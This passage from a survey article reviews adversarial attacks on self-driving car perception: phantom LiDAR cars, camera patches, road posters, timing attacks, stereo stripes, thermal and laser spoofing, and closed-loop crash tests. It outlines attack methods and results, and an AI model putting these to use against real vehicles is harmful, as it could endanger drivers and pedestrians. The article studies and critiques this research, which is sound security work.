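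This is weak evidence, because the experiment varied the memory module and not the pasting. A simpler explanation is that the detector became better at recognising cars. LOT raised the clean score by more than 5 points, and the phantoms are scans of real cars, so a better detector will probably recognise more of them whether or not its developers used pasting. ATLAS's phantoms also obey the occlusion rules that ordinary pasting ignores, so in this respect they resemble real cars more than pasted ones. The claim in the paper's abstract that the study traces the vulnerability to pasting is stronger than the experiment supports.

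Other studies give the idea some indirect support. *Real-Aug* (2023) notes that pasting creates many scan patterns that no LiDAR would record, and gives examples where more realistic pasting reduced false detections. *Context-Aware Data Augmentation for LIDAR 3D Object Detection* (2022) places objects only where they could plausibly stand and reports better accuracy, especially for pedestrians and cyclists. Both results come from ordinary frames, so neither shows that realistic pasting would make a detector reject an injected car.

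Detectors that also use cameras offer another possible test. As *MLF-DET* (2023) explains, some developers paste a matching image patch along with the points to keep the data from the two sensors consistent. If pasting is the cause, a detector trained on such pairs should be harder to fool with a phantom that appears only in the LiDAR data.

### Newer detectors against older ones

*Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues, 2026), accepted at the computer vision conference ECCV, examines whether newer LiDAR detectors withstand attacks better than older ones. It compares PointPillars with the newer PillarNeSt, which both sort LiDAR points into vertical columns called pillars. It also compares CenterPoint with the newer FocalFormer3D, which both sort the points into small 3D cells called voxels. FocalFormer3D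 adds a transformer.

The study used five attacks. Three are white-box attacks that add, remove or move points to lower this confidence:

confidence = √(class probability × predicted IoU)

A fourth white-box attack weakens the internal features that contribute most to detection and strengthens the others. The fifth is LiDAttack, a black-box attack that searches for a small group of harmful points. The table shows how much of its AP for cars each detector lost on nuScenes:

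| Detector | Clean mAP, all classes | Adding | Moving | Removing | Features | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars (older, pillars) | 35.9 | 85% | 10% | 26% | 9% | 0% |
| PillarNeSt (newer, pillars) | 66.9 | 32% | 20% | 25% | 8% | 0% |
| CenterPoint (older, voxels) | 58.0 | 4% | 66% | 15% | 17% | 0% |
| FocalFormer3D (newer, voxels) | 70.5 | 8% | 39% | 21% | 18% | 0% |

Chandorkar and colleagues conclude that newer detectors are as vulnerable as their predecessors, but their results for cars are more mixed. PillarNeSt lost much less than PointPillars when the attack added points, and FocalFormer3D lost less than CenterPoint when the attack moved points. Each newer detector improved on its family's worst weakness but did worse than the older one against at least one other attack. How a detector groups its points seems to matter more than its age. Chandorkar and colleagues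 attribute the weakness of voxel detectors to their reliance on exact point patterns, and that of pillar detectors to how coarsely they summarise each column.

The attacks impaired detection of pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists more than detection of cars. For these road users, moving points reduced FocalFormer3D's AP by 82% and CenterPoint's by 86%. Objects within 20 m were roughly as vulnerable to this attack as those up to 50 m away. The attacks also rotated many of the boxes that still counted as correct detections, which could give the prediction software the wrong heading for a vehicle.

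The study defines attack success rate more strictly than ATLAS. It excludes objects the detector missed in the clean frame and counts an attack as successful if the class changes or the confidence falls below 0.15. According to the University of Wuppertal's *ECCV 2026 Paper Acceptance* (2026), the usual method inflates results by including objects already missed, but the two methods differed by at most 2 percentage points in the study's own comparison on Waymo.

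Chandorkar and colleagues add points that mostly make detectors miss real objects, whereas ATLAS adds complete phantom cars to make detectors report objects that aren't there. Chandorkar and colleagues' conclusion that detectors are robust to black-box attacks is too broad. No detector lost more than about 3% of its AP to LiDAttack, but ATLAS's phantoms also require no access to the model, and up to 54% of them succeeded. A few scattered points seem to be a much weaker black-box attack than a replayed scan of a whole car.

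### Does a second sensor help?

If an attacker alters only one sensor, the other still records the true scene. But a detector benefits only if it can detect that the two disagree, and most fused detectors simply merge the features from both. In ATLAS, LoGoNet received unaltered camera images, yet it accepted 37% of the parked phantoms, as many as any single-frame detector. When the attack deleted every LiDAR point in a 20-degree sector, LoGoNet missed all of the target vehicles, although they were still in the images. Zhang and colleagues explain that LoGoNet uses images to enrich its LiDAR features and doesn't check whether the sensors agree. With a 60-degree sector, where some points survived, LoGoNet missed 68% of the targets, the fewest of any single-frame detector, so the camera images may have helped there.

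In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion Model in Autonomous Driving*, Yang, Ji and colleagues (2023) also left the camera images unchanged. They made a fused detector miss a car by adding a limited number of LiDAR points above the car. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes a black-box LiDAR attack from 2022 that worked on all eight detectors tested, some of which also used cameras.

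Attacks through the camera work as well. Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Fusion is Not Enough*, first searched for the most vulnerable regions of the image. They optimised a pattern over the whole image together with a mask that controlled how strongly it showed in each place, and penalised both high detection scores and a strong mask. The mask therefore stayed strong only where the pattern did the most damage. They then placed optimised patches either on the road or on a target object, in 375 nuScenes frames:

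| Detector | Clean mAP | mAP with road patch | Target's clean score | Target's score with patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion (PKU) | 82.4 | 35.3 | 0.71 | 0.17 |
| BEVFusion (MIT) | 88.6 | 55.3 | 0.71 | 0.22 |
| TransFusion | 75.8 | 75.9 | 0.66 | 0.07 |
| DeepInteraction | 80.7 | 80.8 | 0.66 | 0.11 |
| UVTR | 85.0 | 86.2 | 0.89 | 0.19 |
| PointAugmenting | 72.4 | 71.6 | 0.73 | 0.18 |
| BEVFormer (cameras only) | 51.9 | 51.4 | 0.96 | 0.10 |

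A road patch seriously harmed only the two separately developed detectors named BEVFusion. Both merge camera features into an overhead map of the whole scene, so a patch on empty road can probably affect features near other objects. In the other detectors, the vulnerable regions were mainly on the objects. Cheng and colleagues optimised each road patch for one scene with a stationary car, which is easier than attacking a moving car.

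Patches on the object worked against every detector, even though the LiDAR still recorded the object clearly. The patch would not have affected a LiDAR-only detector, so adding a camera creates a weakness to this attack. Adding LiDAR to cameras does help, and BEVFusion scored much higher than camera-only detectors in the 2023 pixel attacks.

The more influential sensor varies between detectors. Cui and colleagues tested this with their traffic cone by replacing the clean cone with the optimised one in the camera images, in the LiDAR data or in both:

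| Sensors attacked | BEVFusion's confidence | DeepInteraction's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| Camera | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| LiDAR | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Both | 0.18 | 0.02 |

BEVFusion depends more on the cone's shape in the LiDAR data, while DeepInteraction depends more on its appearance. Attacking both sensors did the most damage, but attacking only the camera did almost as much damage to DeepInteraction. In an earlier test, *Adversarial Attacks on Camera-LiDAR Models for 3D Car Detection*, Abdelfattah, Yuan and colleagues (2021) placed an optimised object on the roofs of cars in KITTI data. The object hid the cars more than half the time, and changes to the images contributed more to this than changes to the LiDAR points.

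Detectors that combine cameras with radar instead of LiDAR are also vulnerable. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested five such designs with eight kinds of image change and three kinds of radar change. Even moderate image changes caused severe losses, because the designs rely mainly on the camera. In the natural-corruption tests, BEVFusion relied mainly on LiDAR instead, and its performance collapsed abruptly when most LiDAR points were missing because its cameras could not compensate. *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (2026) reports the same collapse. A second sensor therefore gives a detector only partial protection, and only against attacks on the sensor it relies on less.

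### Correct data at the wrong time

In *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues (2025) describe DejaVu, an attack that changes the timing of sensor data but leaves every pixel and point unchanged. Cameras and LiDAR record at different moments, so the software pairs each image with the point cloud whose timestamp is closest, as long as the difference is within a tolerance such as 0.1 seconds. The software doesn't check the content, so an attacker who changes a timestamp can make it combine a current image with an old point cloud.

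Shahriar and colleagues delayed recorded data by one to five frames. These are the AP scores for cars with a delay of one frame:

| Delayed sensor | MVXNet on KITTI | BEVFusion on nuScenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1 | 88.8 |
| Camera | almost unchanged | about 82 |
| LiDAR | 9.7 | 30.5 |
| Both | about 10 | 9.6 |

They interpret the results as a sign that both detectors rely too heavily on LiDAR. However, part of the loss probably comes from the scoring. A KITTI frame lasts about 0.1 seconds, and a box for a typical car fails the usual overlap rule once it is about 0.83 m out of place. A car moving faster than 8.3 m/s (30 km/h) relative to the sensor covers that distance in one frame. Even a perfect detector would then fail if given the old point cloud, because it would put the box where the car used to be.

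BEVFusion's results support this reading. Its score fell further, from 30.5 when only the LiDAR was late to 9.6 when both sensors were one frame late, even though the sensors then agreed with each other again. Outdated positions must therefore account for much of the lost score, and the current images seem to have corrected some of them when only the LiDAR was late. A position that is 0.1 seconds old is a much smaller problem for a planner than a missing car, so the drop from 84.1 to 9.7 overstates the danger.

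The tracking test gives better evidence that mismatched timing itself does harm. Shahriar and colleagues tested MMF-JDT, which uses both sensors to detect and track objects. They measured *multiple object tracking accuracy*, a score that falls when the system misses objects, reports false ones or confuses one object with another. Delaying both sensors by the same five frames lowered the score by only 1.4%, while random delays of up to five frames lowered it by 60.5%. Delaying only the camera by three frames lowered it by 73%. Random delays also put frames out of order, so they disrupt more than the match between the sensors.

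Shahriar and colleagues tested the feasibility of the attack on a small network of Raspberry Pi computers that replayed KITTI data. One malicious computer posed as the most accurate clock, and the others synchronised to it. It repeatedly set its clock back 0.2 seconds, which made the software pair data from different moments. The researchers also replayed old LiDAR scans to Autoware, an open-source driving system, in a simulator. In one run the car failed to detect an oncoming truck and hit it, and in another it braked for a vehicle that had already passed. Autoware's object detection relied mainly on LiDAR in these runs, so the results show the danger of outdated data more than a weakness of combining sensors. The attack requires access to the car's internal network, and the researchers have not tried it on a real vehicle.

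## Physical tests with printed objects, light and lasers

Tests on recorded data alter the image or point cloud directly, but an attacker on a road can change only the scene or the signals that reach a sensor. A camera records a printed poster correctly, so if the detector reports a car there, the flaw is in the learned model. A laser aimed at a LiDAR exploits a flaw in the sensor and can erase a pedestrian from the point cloud. Better training may teach a detector to ignore the poster, but even a perfect detector can't find a pedestrian whose points the LiDAR never recorded.

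### What a printed pattern has to survive

A printed patch looks different from every distance and angle, and the printer, sunlight and shade all change its colours. None of this affects a digital patch, which puts the intended colours directly into the intended pixels.

Distance alone removes most of the pattern. Suppose a camera 1.5 m above the road has a focal length of 1,250 pixels, and a poster 2 m wide and 4 m long lies flat in the lane ahead:

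width in pixels = 1,250 × 2 / distance to the centre

height in pixels = 1,250 × 1.5 × (1 / distance to the near edge − 1 / distance to the far edge)

The poster covers about 294 × 110 pixels when its centre is 8.5 m away and about 125 × 19 at 20 m, a 93% reduction in image area. An upright sign would lose 82% over the same distance. The flat poster loses more because the viewing angle also becomes shallower.

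A change of one brightness level was enough to defeat BEVFormer in digital tests, but it would probably vanish in print because printers and cameras both distort colours. Where two cameras' fields of view overlap, both capture the same object from slightly different positions. A digital attack can put an unrelated pattern into each image, but a printed pattern has to work in both.

The usual solution is to optimise the pattern over many random viewing conditions at once. Athalye and colleagues introduced this method in 2018 as *expectation over transformation* (EoT). Wang, He and colleagues, in *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats! Road-Style Adversarial Creation Attack for Visual 3D Detection*, use it in AdvRoad, an attack from 2026 that makes detectors report a car where only a poster lies on the road. The formula is:

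choose δ to maximise the sum, over all scenes x and transformations t, of log p(y* | R(x, δ, t))

Here R draws the pattern δ into scene x under conditions t, such as a position on the road, and p is the probability that the detector gives the attacker's desired output y*. There are far too many combinations to try them all, so the software samples a few at random for each step of the search.

Because of the logarithm, a pattern that works moderately well everywhere scores higher than one that works almost perfectly in one place and rarely elsewhere. For example, a pattern that succeeds with a probability of 0.99 at 8 m and 0.01 at 12 m has a sum of −4.6, while one that succeeds with a probability of 0.6 at both distances has a sum of −1.0, so the search selects the second. The search does not select for success under conditions it never sampled.

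For a flat poster, Wang, He and colleagues make the drawing step consistent in 3D:

1. Choose a free spot on the road and place the poster there in 3D.
2. Use the camera's known position and optics to calculate where the four corners appear in the image.
3. For each pixel between those corners, calculate which point on the road it shows.
4. Look up the poster's colour at that point, blending neighbouring colours where necessary.

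The poster then has the correct size and perspective from every viewpoint. Each step also passes gradients back from the image to the poster, and the search uses them to choose which part of the poster to change. Solid objects need a *rendered texture* instead. The software wraps the pattern around a 3D model and works out which parts of the surface each camera can see. The recorded-data tests used this approach for their inserted cars and traffic cones, but the objects' success depends on how closely the renderer reproduces real paint, shadows and reflections.

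### Signs, from stickers to generated images

Eykholt and colleagues published RP2, short for Robust Physical Perturbations, in 2018. It searches for a change to a road sign that minimises a sum of three terms:

λ × size of the change + penalty for colours that are hard to print + average loss for the wrong label the attacker wants

The average covers photographs of the sign from different distances and angles, and digitally altered copies. A first search finds the regions of the sign that most affect the classifier, and a second search limits the changes to sticker shapes in those regions. In a stationary test at up to about 12 m, black and white stickers made a classifier label a stop sign as a speed limit sign in every photograph. When filmed from a moving car, they caused the same error in 84.8% of the video frames tested. The classifier received images cropped to the sign, so the test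 didn't show whether a detector would find the sign in a full street scene, or whether a car would fail to stop.

In 2018, Zhao and colleagues designed altered objects to fool full detectors, but the objects transferred poorly to other detectors. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) retested one of them on eight detectors by pasting it into 1,000 varied scenes. It succeeded in 98.6% of cases on the detector it was designed for and in 0.5% to 20.4% on the other seven.

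Their own attack, DiffSign, searches over the inputs to an image generator instead of over separate pixels, which keeps the result looking like a logo or street art. The generator has to match a text description and also minimise this loss:

detection loss = the mean, over the boxes that best overlap the image, of max(0, threshold − confidence in the target sign)²

A box stops contributing once its confidence passes the detector's threshold, so the search concentrates on boxes the detector still rejects. In the same digital test, DiffSign averaged 82.7% over the eight detectors, with a low of 42.0%.

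For the outdoor test, Ma and colleagues printed the images as posters 60 cm square and filmed them from up to 30 m away at several angles. The table shows the share of video frames in which the detector reported the false sign:

| Light | False stop sign | False 5 km/h limit |
|---|---|---|
| Sunny (about 18,000 lux) | 85.4% | 97.7% |
| Cloudy (about 7,000 lux) | 74.7% | 98.8% |
| Night (about 80 lux) | 47.8% | 96.6% |

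The false speed limit may work better because Ma and colleagues could start from a picture of a real sign and replace the number with something else, such as a robot. They could do this because the generator had little information about Chinese speed limit signs. Starting from a real sign raised the success rate in digital tests from 14.6% to 82.5%. The resulting image probably keeps more of a real sign's shape and colours than one made from scratch.

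Success also varies with distance. On a sunny day and from straight ahead, the detector YOLO v4 reported the false stop sign in every frame from less than 10 m, but in only 17% of frames from 25 to 30 m. Faster R-CNN reported it in every frame at every distance. The tests did not measure whether a car would have time to react to a false sign, which depends partly on the distance at which it is detected. DiffSign also fooled the sign readers in two production cars.

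These errors come from the learned model, since the camera recorded the posters correctly. When Ma and colleagues removed the detection loss, the attack's success rate on stop signs in digital tests fell from 82.2% to 0.9%, so the generator's ordinary pictures rarely fooled the detector. Of 121 people, 21% thought the DiffSign image showed a real stop sign, compared with 90% for an actual one.

A further experiment suggests what the detector relies on. Ma and colleagues generated stop-sign images with particular features missing and showed them to the detector and to 100 people:

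| Missing feature | Detector reports a stop sign | People see a stop sign |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 82% | 19% |
| Pattern | 71% | 37% |
| Colour | 69% | 28% |
| Shape | 62% | 35% |
| All four | 54% | 16% |

People were least likely to recognise the sign when its text was missing, while the detector's performance fell most when the shape was removed. There were only three images of each kind, so the exact order means little, but the gap between the detector and people is large in every row. The features involved also differ from the fragile patterns that Ilyas and colleagues studied, because a driver can see the shape and colour of a DiffSign poster but gives them less weight than the missing word.

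### Phantom cars from posters on the road

AdvRoad attacks detectors that estimate 3D boxes and so must place the phantom car at a particular spot. Wang, He and colleagues photographed roads from a drone and cropped more than 2,000 patches of plain road surface from the images. They then trained a generator to produce posters that made the detector report a car and that a second network could not distinguish from these patches. Next, they adapted each poster to the scene where they would place it, keeping the generator fixed so that the poster still looked like road.

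They placed 2 × 4 m posters 7 to 10 m from the test car in 1,000 nuScenes frames, with two positions per frame. An attack succeeds if the detector reports a box whose centre is within 2 m of the poster's centre. This rule suits phantoms much better than the strict overlap rule in ATLAS. The controls are also unusually informative:

| Detector (image network) | No poster | Random pattern | Photo of a car | AdvRoad |
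|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVDet (ResNet50) | 1.5% | 8.0% | 30.4% | 62.6% |
| BEVDet (Swin-T) | 1.2% | 1.7% | 25.7% | 60.2% |
| BEVDet4D (ResNet50) | 1.2% | 3.4% | 45.1% | 49.1% |
| BEVDet4D (Swin-T) | 1.2% | 1.4% | 23.4% | 39.1% |
| BEVFormer (ResNet50) | 1.4% | 1.4% | 6.3% | 44.5% |
| BEVFormer (Swin-T) | 1.5% | 1.5% | 20.9% | 37.3% |

A photograph of a car lying flat on the road fooled one version of BEVDet4D almost as often as the optimised poster did. The detector evidently identifies cars by their appearance, whether or not the object has any height. An advertisement on the road could cause the same mistake without an attacker. The photograph rarely fooled BEVFormer with ResNet50, so most of the poster's success against that model came from optimisation.

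Without the second stage, posters straight from the generator fooled BEVDet with ResNet50 in only 23.4% of cases, less often than the photograph did. The 62.6% in the table therefore applies to an attacker who knows the detector's internals and has already photographed the site. Making the poster look like road also makes the attack less effective. An earlier attack by the same group, which allowed any colours, reached 91% on BEVDet and 82.6% on BEVFormer, but its posters were conspicuous. The evidence that AdvRoad's posters are harder to notice comes from LPIPS, a software measure of visual difference. By this measure, pasting in an AdvRoad poster changed the scene only about 30% to 40% less than pasting in a random pattern.

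For the physical test, Wang, He and colleagues trained a detector for their own camera, printed a poster on cheap banner cloth and laid it on the ground:

| Condition | Success rate | Successes / attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Sunlight | 49.4% | 170 / 344 |
| Partly covered poster | 43.8% | 92 / 210 |
| Wrinkled poster | 40.2% | 103 / 256 |
| Shade | 28.3% | 78 / 276 |
| Indoors | 19.5% | 57 / 292 |

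Poor light weakened the attack more than wrinkles or partial covering did, even though the search had included random changes in brightness and contrast. The printed poster worked less often than most of the digital ones, but they were tested on different detectors, so the difference doesn't measure how much printing weakened the attack.

Wang, He and colleagues call a digital error rate above 40% catastrophic, because a phantom car within 10 m could trigger emergency braking. Whether the car brakes depends on how long the phantom lasts. At 30 km/h, a car goes from 10 m to 7 m away in 0.36 seconds, or about four camera frames at nuScenes's rate. On KITTI scenes, the posters worked best at 9 to 10 m and were weaker farther away, as the pixel calculation would predict. A tracker that waits for several consistent detections might never pass the phantom to the planner.

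### Plain stripes and stereo cameras

A stereo camera measures distance with two lenses a short way apart. The software finds the same point in both images and measures how far it has shifted sideways:

distance = focal length × gap between the lenses / shift

With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a gap of 0.12 m, a shift of 12 pixels means a distance of 10 m. The calculation is reliable only if the software matches the right points, and a repeating pattern offers several matches that look almost equally good. If the software picks one that is 4 pixels off, the object appears to be 15 m away when the shift is too small, or 7.5 m away when it is too large. The first error is larger because distance is inversely proportional to the shift.

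In *Illusion of Depth*, Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026) found that simple repeating patterns can control the estimated distance of a real obstacle. On the ZED2, a commercial stereo camera, they could make obstacles appear up to 20 m farther away or 12 m closer. They trace the weakness to stereo cameras' pixel sampling and calibration, which can influence the match the software chooses between the two images.

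The patterns used no machine-learning optimisation, whereas *DepthVanish* (2025) optimises the structure of a striped patch to make objects disappear from stereo depth maps. The *DoubleStar* attack (2021) used two projected lights. The software matched a bright spot in the left image with a different one in the right image, as if they were the same object, and so reported an obstacle close to the camera.

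The stripes affected two classical matching algorithms, which involve no training, and also three neural networks and a method that combines stereo with LiDAR. Biased training data therefore can't be the whole explanation. The ambiguity is already in the pair of images, and both the classical algorithms and the networks have to resolve it, so the flaw is hard to assign to the sensor or the model alone. It clearly differs from the flaw in AdvRoad, where a better detector could tell from a single correct image that the poster is flat.

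According to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), Bhupathiraju and colleagues projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, and the perception system estimated that part of the vehicle was closer than it was. In a driving test, a half-second attack triggered emergency braking in a widely used autonomous driving framework. The team reached speeds of up to 40 km/h only in simulation.

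The result is also useful as a stress test, because fences and other regularly spaced objects can cause the same error. Sara Rampazzi, who led the work, told the University of Florida that the effect is a safety problem because it can happen naturally. But the 20 m shift is a worst case for a pattern chosen to cause it, and the team has not reported how often ordinary fences produce a shift large enough to make a car brake.

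### False light and heat in cameras

Light attacks on cameras exploit the difference between a scene and the way a camera records it. Many cheap cameras expose an image row by row, a design known as a *rolling shutter*. A lamp that flickers faster than people can see is on for some rows and off for others, which puts stripes across the image. In *Invisible Perturbations*, Sayles, Hooda and colleagues (2021) controlled these stripes to make an image classifier give a chosen wrong label in up to 84% of attempts. The attack needs both the rolling shutter, which produces the stripes, and a weakness in the learned model, which lets the attacker choose the wrong label. The classifier was a general one trained on ImageNet, not part of a driving system.

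High dynamic range (HDR) cameras often take several exposures of a scene in quick succession and merge them into one image. Short exposures preserve detail in bright areas, and long ones capture dark areas. The merging works properly only if the light stays the same between exposures. *Lights, Camera, Attack* (2026) uses pulsed light to create mismatches between them. On a Wyze camera, the pulsed light triggered the built-in response to poor visibility in all ten trials. Continuous light and light that flashed at random frequencies never did, so brightness alone does not explain the effect. Cameras that capture the full range in a single shot do not have this weakness.

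Thermal cameras detect warm bodies in darkness and fog, and robotaxi companies such as Zoox have added them to their vehicles. In *The Heat is On*, Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues (2026) describe three flaws in how these cameras form an image.

A hot object can make pedestrians harder to detect in thermal images by reducing their contrast with the background. A thermal camera has to fit a wide range of temperatures into 256 brightness levels. If it does so linearly, a pedestrian 10 degrees warmer than the background stands out by about 128 levels in a scene that spans 20 degrees, but by only about 13 levels if a hot object stretches the range to 200 degrees. Thermal cameras use nonlinear methods to avoid this, but Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues found that these methods can behave almost linearly in scenes with large temperature differences. The effect lowered pedestrian mAP by up to 50%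 on a public thermal dataset, and by 45% in models that also used an ordinary camera.

A heat source can also distort the camera's calibration, which regularly corrects each pixel for drift. A false shape then appears in the image minutes after the source has gone. Reflections inside the lens can also produce ghost images in the shape of the heat source.

In driving tests at up to 40 km/h, pedestrian detection failed in up to 100% of cases, and attempts to create false obstacles succeeded up to 91% of the time. Hot objects already in the environment can trigger the same flaws without an attacker.

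A sensor can also go wrong without an active signal. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (He, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) studies scratches on a camera lens, which interact with light in the scene and can shift the depth that the software estimates.

### Electromagnetic and laser attacks on LiDAR

A LiDAR can't always distinguish the echo of its own pulse from another pulse of the same kind of light, so an attacker who sends a stronger pulse can replace the true measurement. In an injection attack, the attacker times false pulses to create points where there is no object. In a removal attack, a rapid stream of pulses masks the real echoes and scatters the measured distances at random.

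LiDAR can also be attacked with electromagnetic interference, which can induce false signals in its electronics. Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2024) used this method in *PhantomLiDAR*. Earlier attacks had focused on the receiver, but *PhantomLiDAR* also targeted the parts that steer the beam and the sensors that monitor the LiDAR's own condition. It lists four effects: disturbing points, removing them, adding false ones and switching the LiDAR off. No detector can prevent the loss of data when the LiDAR shuts down, although the car's other systems can register that the data has stopped.

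Manufacturers gave newer LiDARs two features to stop units on different cars from interfering with one another, and both also make laser attacks harder. *Timing randomisation* varies when the LiDAR fires its pulses, so an attacker can't predict where a false pulse will place a point. *Pulse fingerprinting* varies the gap between paired pulses, and the LiDAR accepts only echoes with the right gap.

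### A laser attack on a car at 60 km/h

Before 2025, researchers had carried out laser attacks on LiDARs moving at no more than 5 km/h and from no more than 15 m away. Aiming is one difficulty, because at 100 m an error of one degree misses by about 1.7 m, far more than the width of a LiDAR. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, which Sato, Suzuki and colleagues presented at the security conference NDSS in 2025, describes a system that aims at the infrared light a LiDAR constantly emits. An infrared camera finds the source, software tracks it, and a motor turns the attack laser towards it.

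Sato and colleagues tested the system on a straight, flat private road. The attack equipment stood 2 m from the lane, and a pedestrian stood 10 m away from it, also 2 m outside the lane. A person drove a car with a roof-mounted LiDAR towards them at six speeds from 10 to 60 km/h, with four runs per speed. The attack began when the car was about 110 m from the equipment, and they measured its effect over the last 70 m before the pedestrian.

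They attacked one LiDAR without reported fingerprinting (the Livox Horizon) and one with it (the Hesai AT128). For the AT128, they used a version that sends pulses only while the LiDAR is scanning the target. This keeps the laser from overheating and allows a much faster stream, so that some pulses match the expected gap by chance. The table compares attack success at 60 km/h with the share of frames in which the detector missed the pedestrian without any attack:

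| Distance to pedestrian | Horizon: attack success | Horizon: missed without attack | AT128: attack success | AT128: missed without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 100% | 24% | 100% | 0% |
| 50–60 m | 100% | 6% | 100% | 0% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 11% | 100% | 30% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 0% | 87% | 47% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 0% | 50% | 51% |
| 10–20 m | 85% | 0% | 72% | 50% |
| 0–10 m | 85% | 50% | 27% | 68% |

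In the Horizon test, the detector always found the pedestrian between 10 and 40 m without an attack and almost never did between 20 and 40 m with one. A car at 60 km/h needs about 20 m to brake to a stop, not counting reaction time, so by the time the detector found the pedestrian again in some frames, the car could not have stopped in time. At that speed, the car travels from 70 m to 20 m away in three seconds, long enough for Waymo's baseline tracker to drop even its strongest track. The attack's success didn't decline with speed, so the aiming system kept up.

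The AT128 result is much weaker at close range. If the success rate counts every frame in which the detector misses the pedestrian, the attack had no measurable effect between 20 and 30 m, because the detector missed the pedestrian just as often without it. Under 10 m, the detector missed the pedestrian less often with the attack than without it, which suggests that the two sets of runs differed in other ways. The attack had a clear effect beyond 50 m, where the success rate rose from 0% without it to 100% with it. Sato and colleagues say the rate fell at shorter distances because the equipment failed to detect the LiDAR's light during some scans, so the attack didn't start.

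The stationary tests are stronger evidence that the attack can defeat fingerprinting. Within a sector 20 degrees wide and 16 degrees high, the attack removed all of the AT128's points and 96% of those from the Hesai XT32, another LiDAR with fingerprinting. In a sector 60 degrees wide, it removed 90% and 38%, respectively. The AT128 figures match those that ATLAS uses to simulate removal. Outdoors, the attack also hid a parked car 12 m from the XT32 in 98% of frames over 15 seconds.

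Sato and colleagues tested injection at 60 km/h on the Velodyne VLP-32c, an older LiDAR with a predictable scan pattern. They created a false wall at a fixed place on the road. The wall averaged 1,016 points from 20 to 30 m away and 248 points from 50 to 60 m away. The phantoms of 500 to 1,000 points in ATLAS are therefore realistic for this kind of LiDAR. Sato and colleagues expect such a wall to cause hard braking, but at this speed they measured only the number of points. Timing randomisation blocks this attack on newer models.

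### A low-speed test with driving software in control

In a separate test, the open-source driving system Autoware controlled a small development vehicle with a VLP-32c lidar. For the removal attack, Sato and colleagues placed an inflatable mock car the size of an SUV in the vehicle's path and limited its speed to 5 km/h to avoid damage. The vehicle stopped 7 m before the mock car when there was no attack, but during the attack Autoware stayed in its open-road mode and the vehicle hit the mock car. For the injection attack, the vehicle drove at up to 15 km/h, stopped in front of a false wall and stayed there throughout the attack.

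Autoware used a simple geometric method that groups nearby points into objects, so the collision came from missing obstacle points rather than a neural network error. Retraining a detector would not have prevented it, which makes the result more general in one respect. But because the method used only LiDAR points, the system had no second source of evidence. A camera would still have captured the mock car, and a planner could have slowed the vehicle when part of the point cloud turned into noise.

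Sato and colleagues could not test a software-controlled vehicle at high speed at their facility, but they believe a high-speed collision is very likely feasible. Before publishing, they informed companies that build Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles. They acknowledge that robotaxis may have countermeasures. A car with several LiDARs, cameras and radar would be a harder target, and their equipment can track only one LiDAR at a time.

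## Closed-loop simulation: when a perception error becomes a driving error

Sato and colleagues limited the speed to 5 km/h when they let software drive into a mock car, because a faster crash could have wrecked the vehicle. Researchers usually study the effects of perception errors at normal speeds in closed-loop tests, where the software steers and brakes a simulated car. They can count crashes and traffic violations as well as missed objects.

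### From a missed object to a crash

A perception error matters only while the car still has room to act on a correct detection. That depends on the braking distance:

braking distance = speed² / (2 × deceleration)

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, use a deceleration of 6.0 m/s² for hard braking and 3.4 m/s² for gentle braking, which give these distances:

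| Speed | Hard braking | Gentle braking |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph (40 km/h) | 10 m | 18 m |
| 30 mph (48 km/h) | 15 m | 26 m |
| 35 mph (56 km/h) | 20 m | 36 m |

Suppose a detector normally detects a stop sign from 25 m away and the car drives at 30 mph. An attack that works only beyond 25 m has no effect, because the detector would have missed the sign anyway. An attack that works only within 15 m comes too late, provided the planner continues a stop it has already begun. To make the car run the sign, the attack has to work between 25 m and 15 m away, a stretch the car covers in 0.75 seconds.

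Tracking filters out brief errors. The tracker in Baidu Apollo, an open-source driving system, starts following an object after four detections in a row and drops it after six misses in a row. A hiding attack therefore has to prevent the track from starting or cause six consecutive misses. Waiting longer before dropping an object protects against hiding attacks, but it also prolongs the effect of an appearing attack. Some trackers wait for 40 misses. At 20 frames per second, a phantom that fools the detector for 0.2 seconds then stays on the object list for another two seconds.

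The planner may also ignore what the detector reports. To test false stop signs, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (*Dynamic Deception*, 2026) needed a driving model that stops at real ones. Of 27 models available for the CARLA simulator, only SimLingo stopped as required. They suggest that the others learned to give stop signs a low priority because CARLA's scoring system gives only a mild penalty for running one. An attack on stop-sign detection would probably have had little effect on those models.

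### Five stop-sign attacks that caused no violations

Wang and colleagues tested whether published attacks would make a car run a stop sign. They printed attacked signs at full size, placed them beside a real road and filmed them with a phone from 45 m down to 4 m. They divided this distance into nine ranges and measured how often four object detectors found the sign in each.

They then used these detection rates in the SVL simulator. If a detector had missed the sign in 60% of the real frames in a given range, the simulation randomly deleted 60% of the correct detections in that range. The rest of the simulated driving system consisted of a standard tracker, Apollo's lane-following planner and a speed controller of the type used in openpilot.

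The attacks were RP2, SIB (from Zhao and colleagues), and FTE (from 2022). None of the original teams supplied code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt RP2 and FTE themselves and, for SIB, printed sign images from the SIB team. The rebuilt RP2 sign succeeded in 61.0% of frames within 30 feet, close to the original 63.5%. SIB had almost no effect on their copy of Faster R-CNN, perhaps because the SIB team had attacked a differently trained network.

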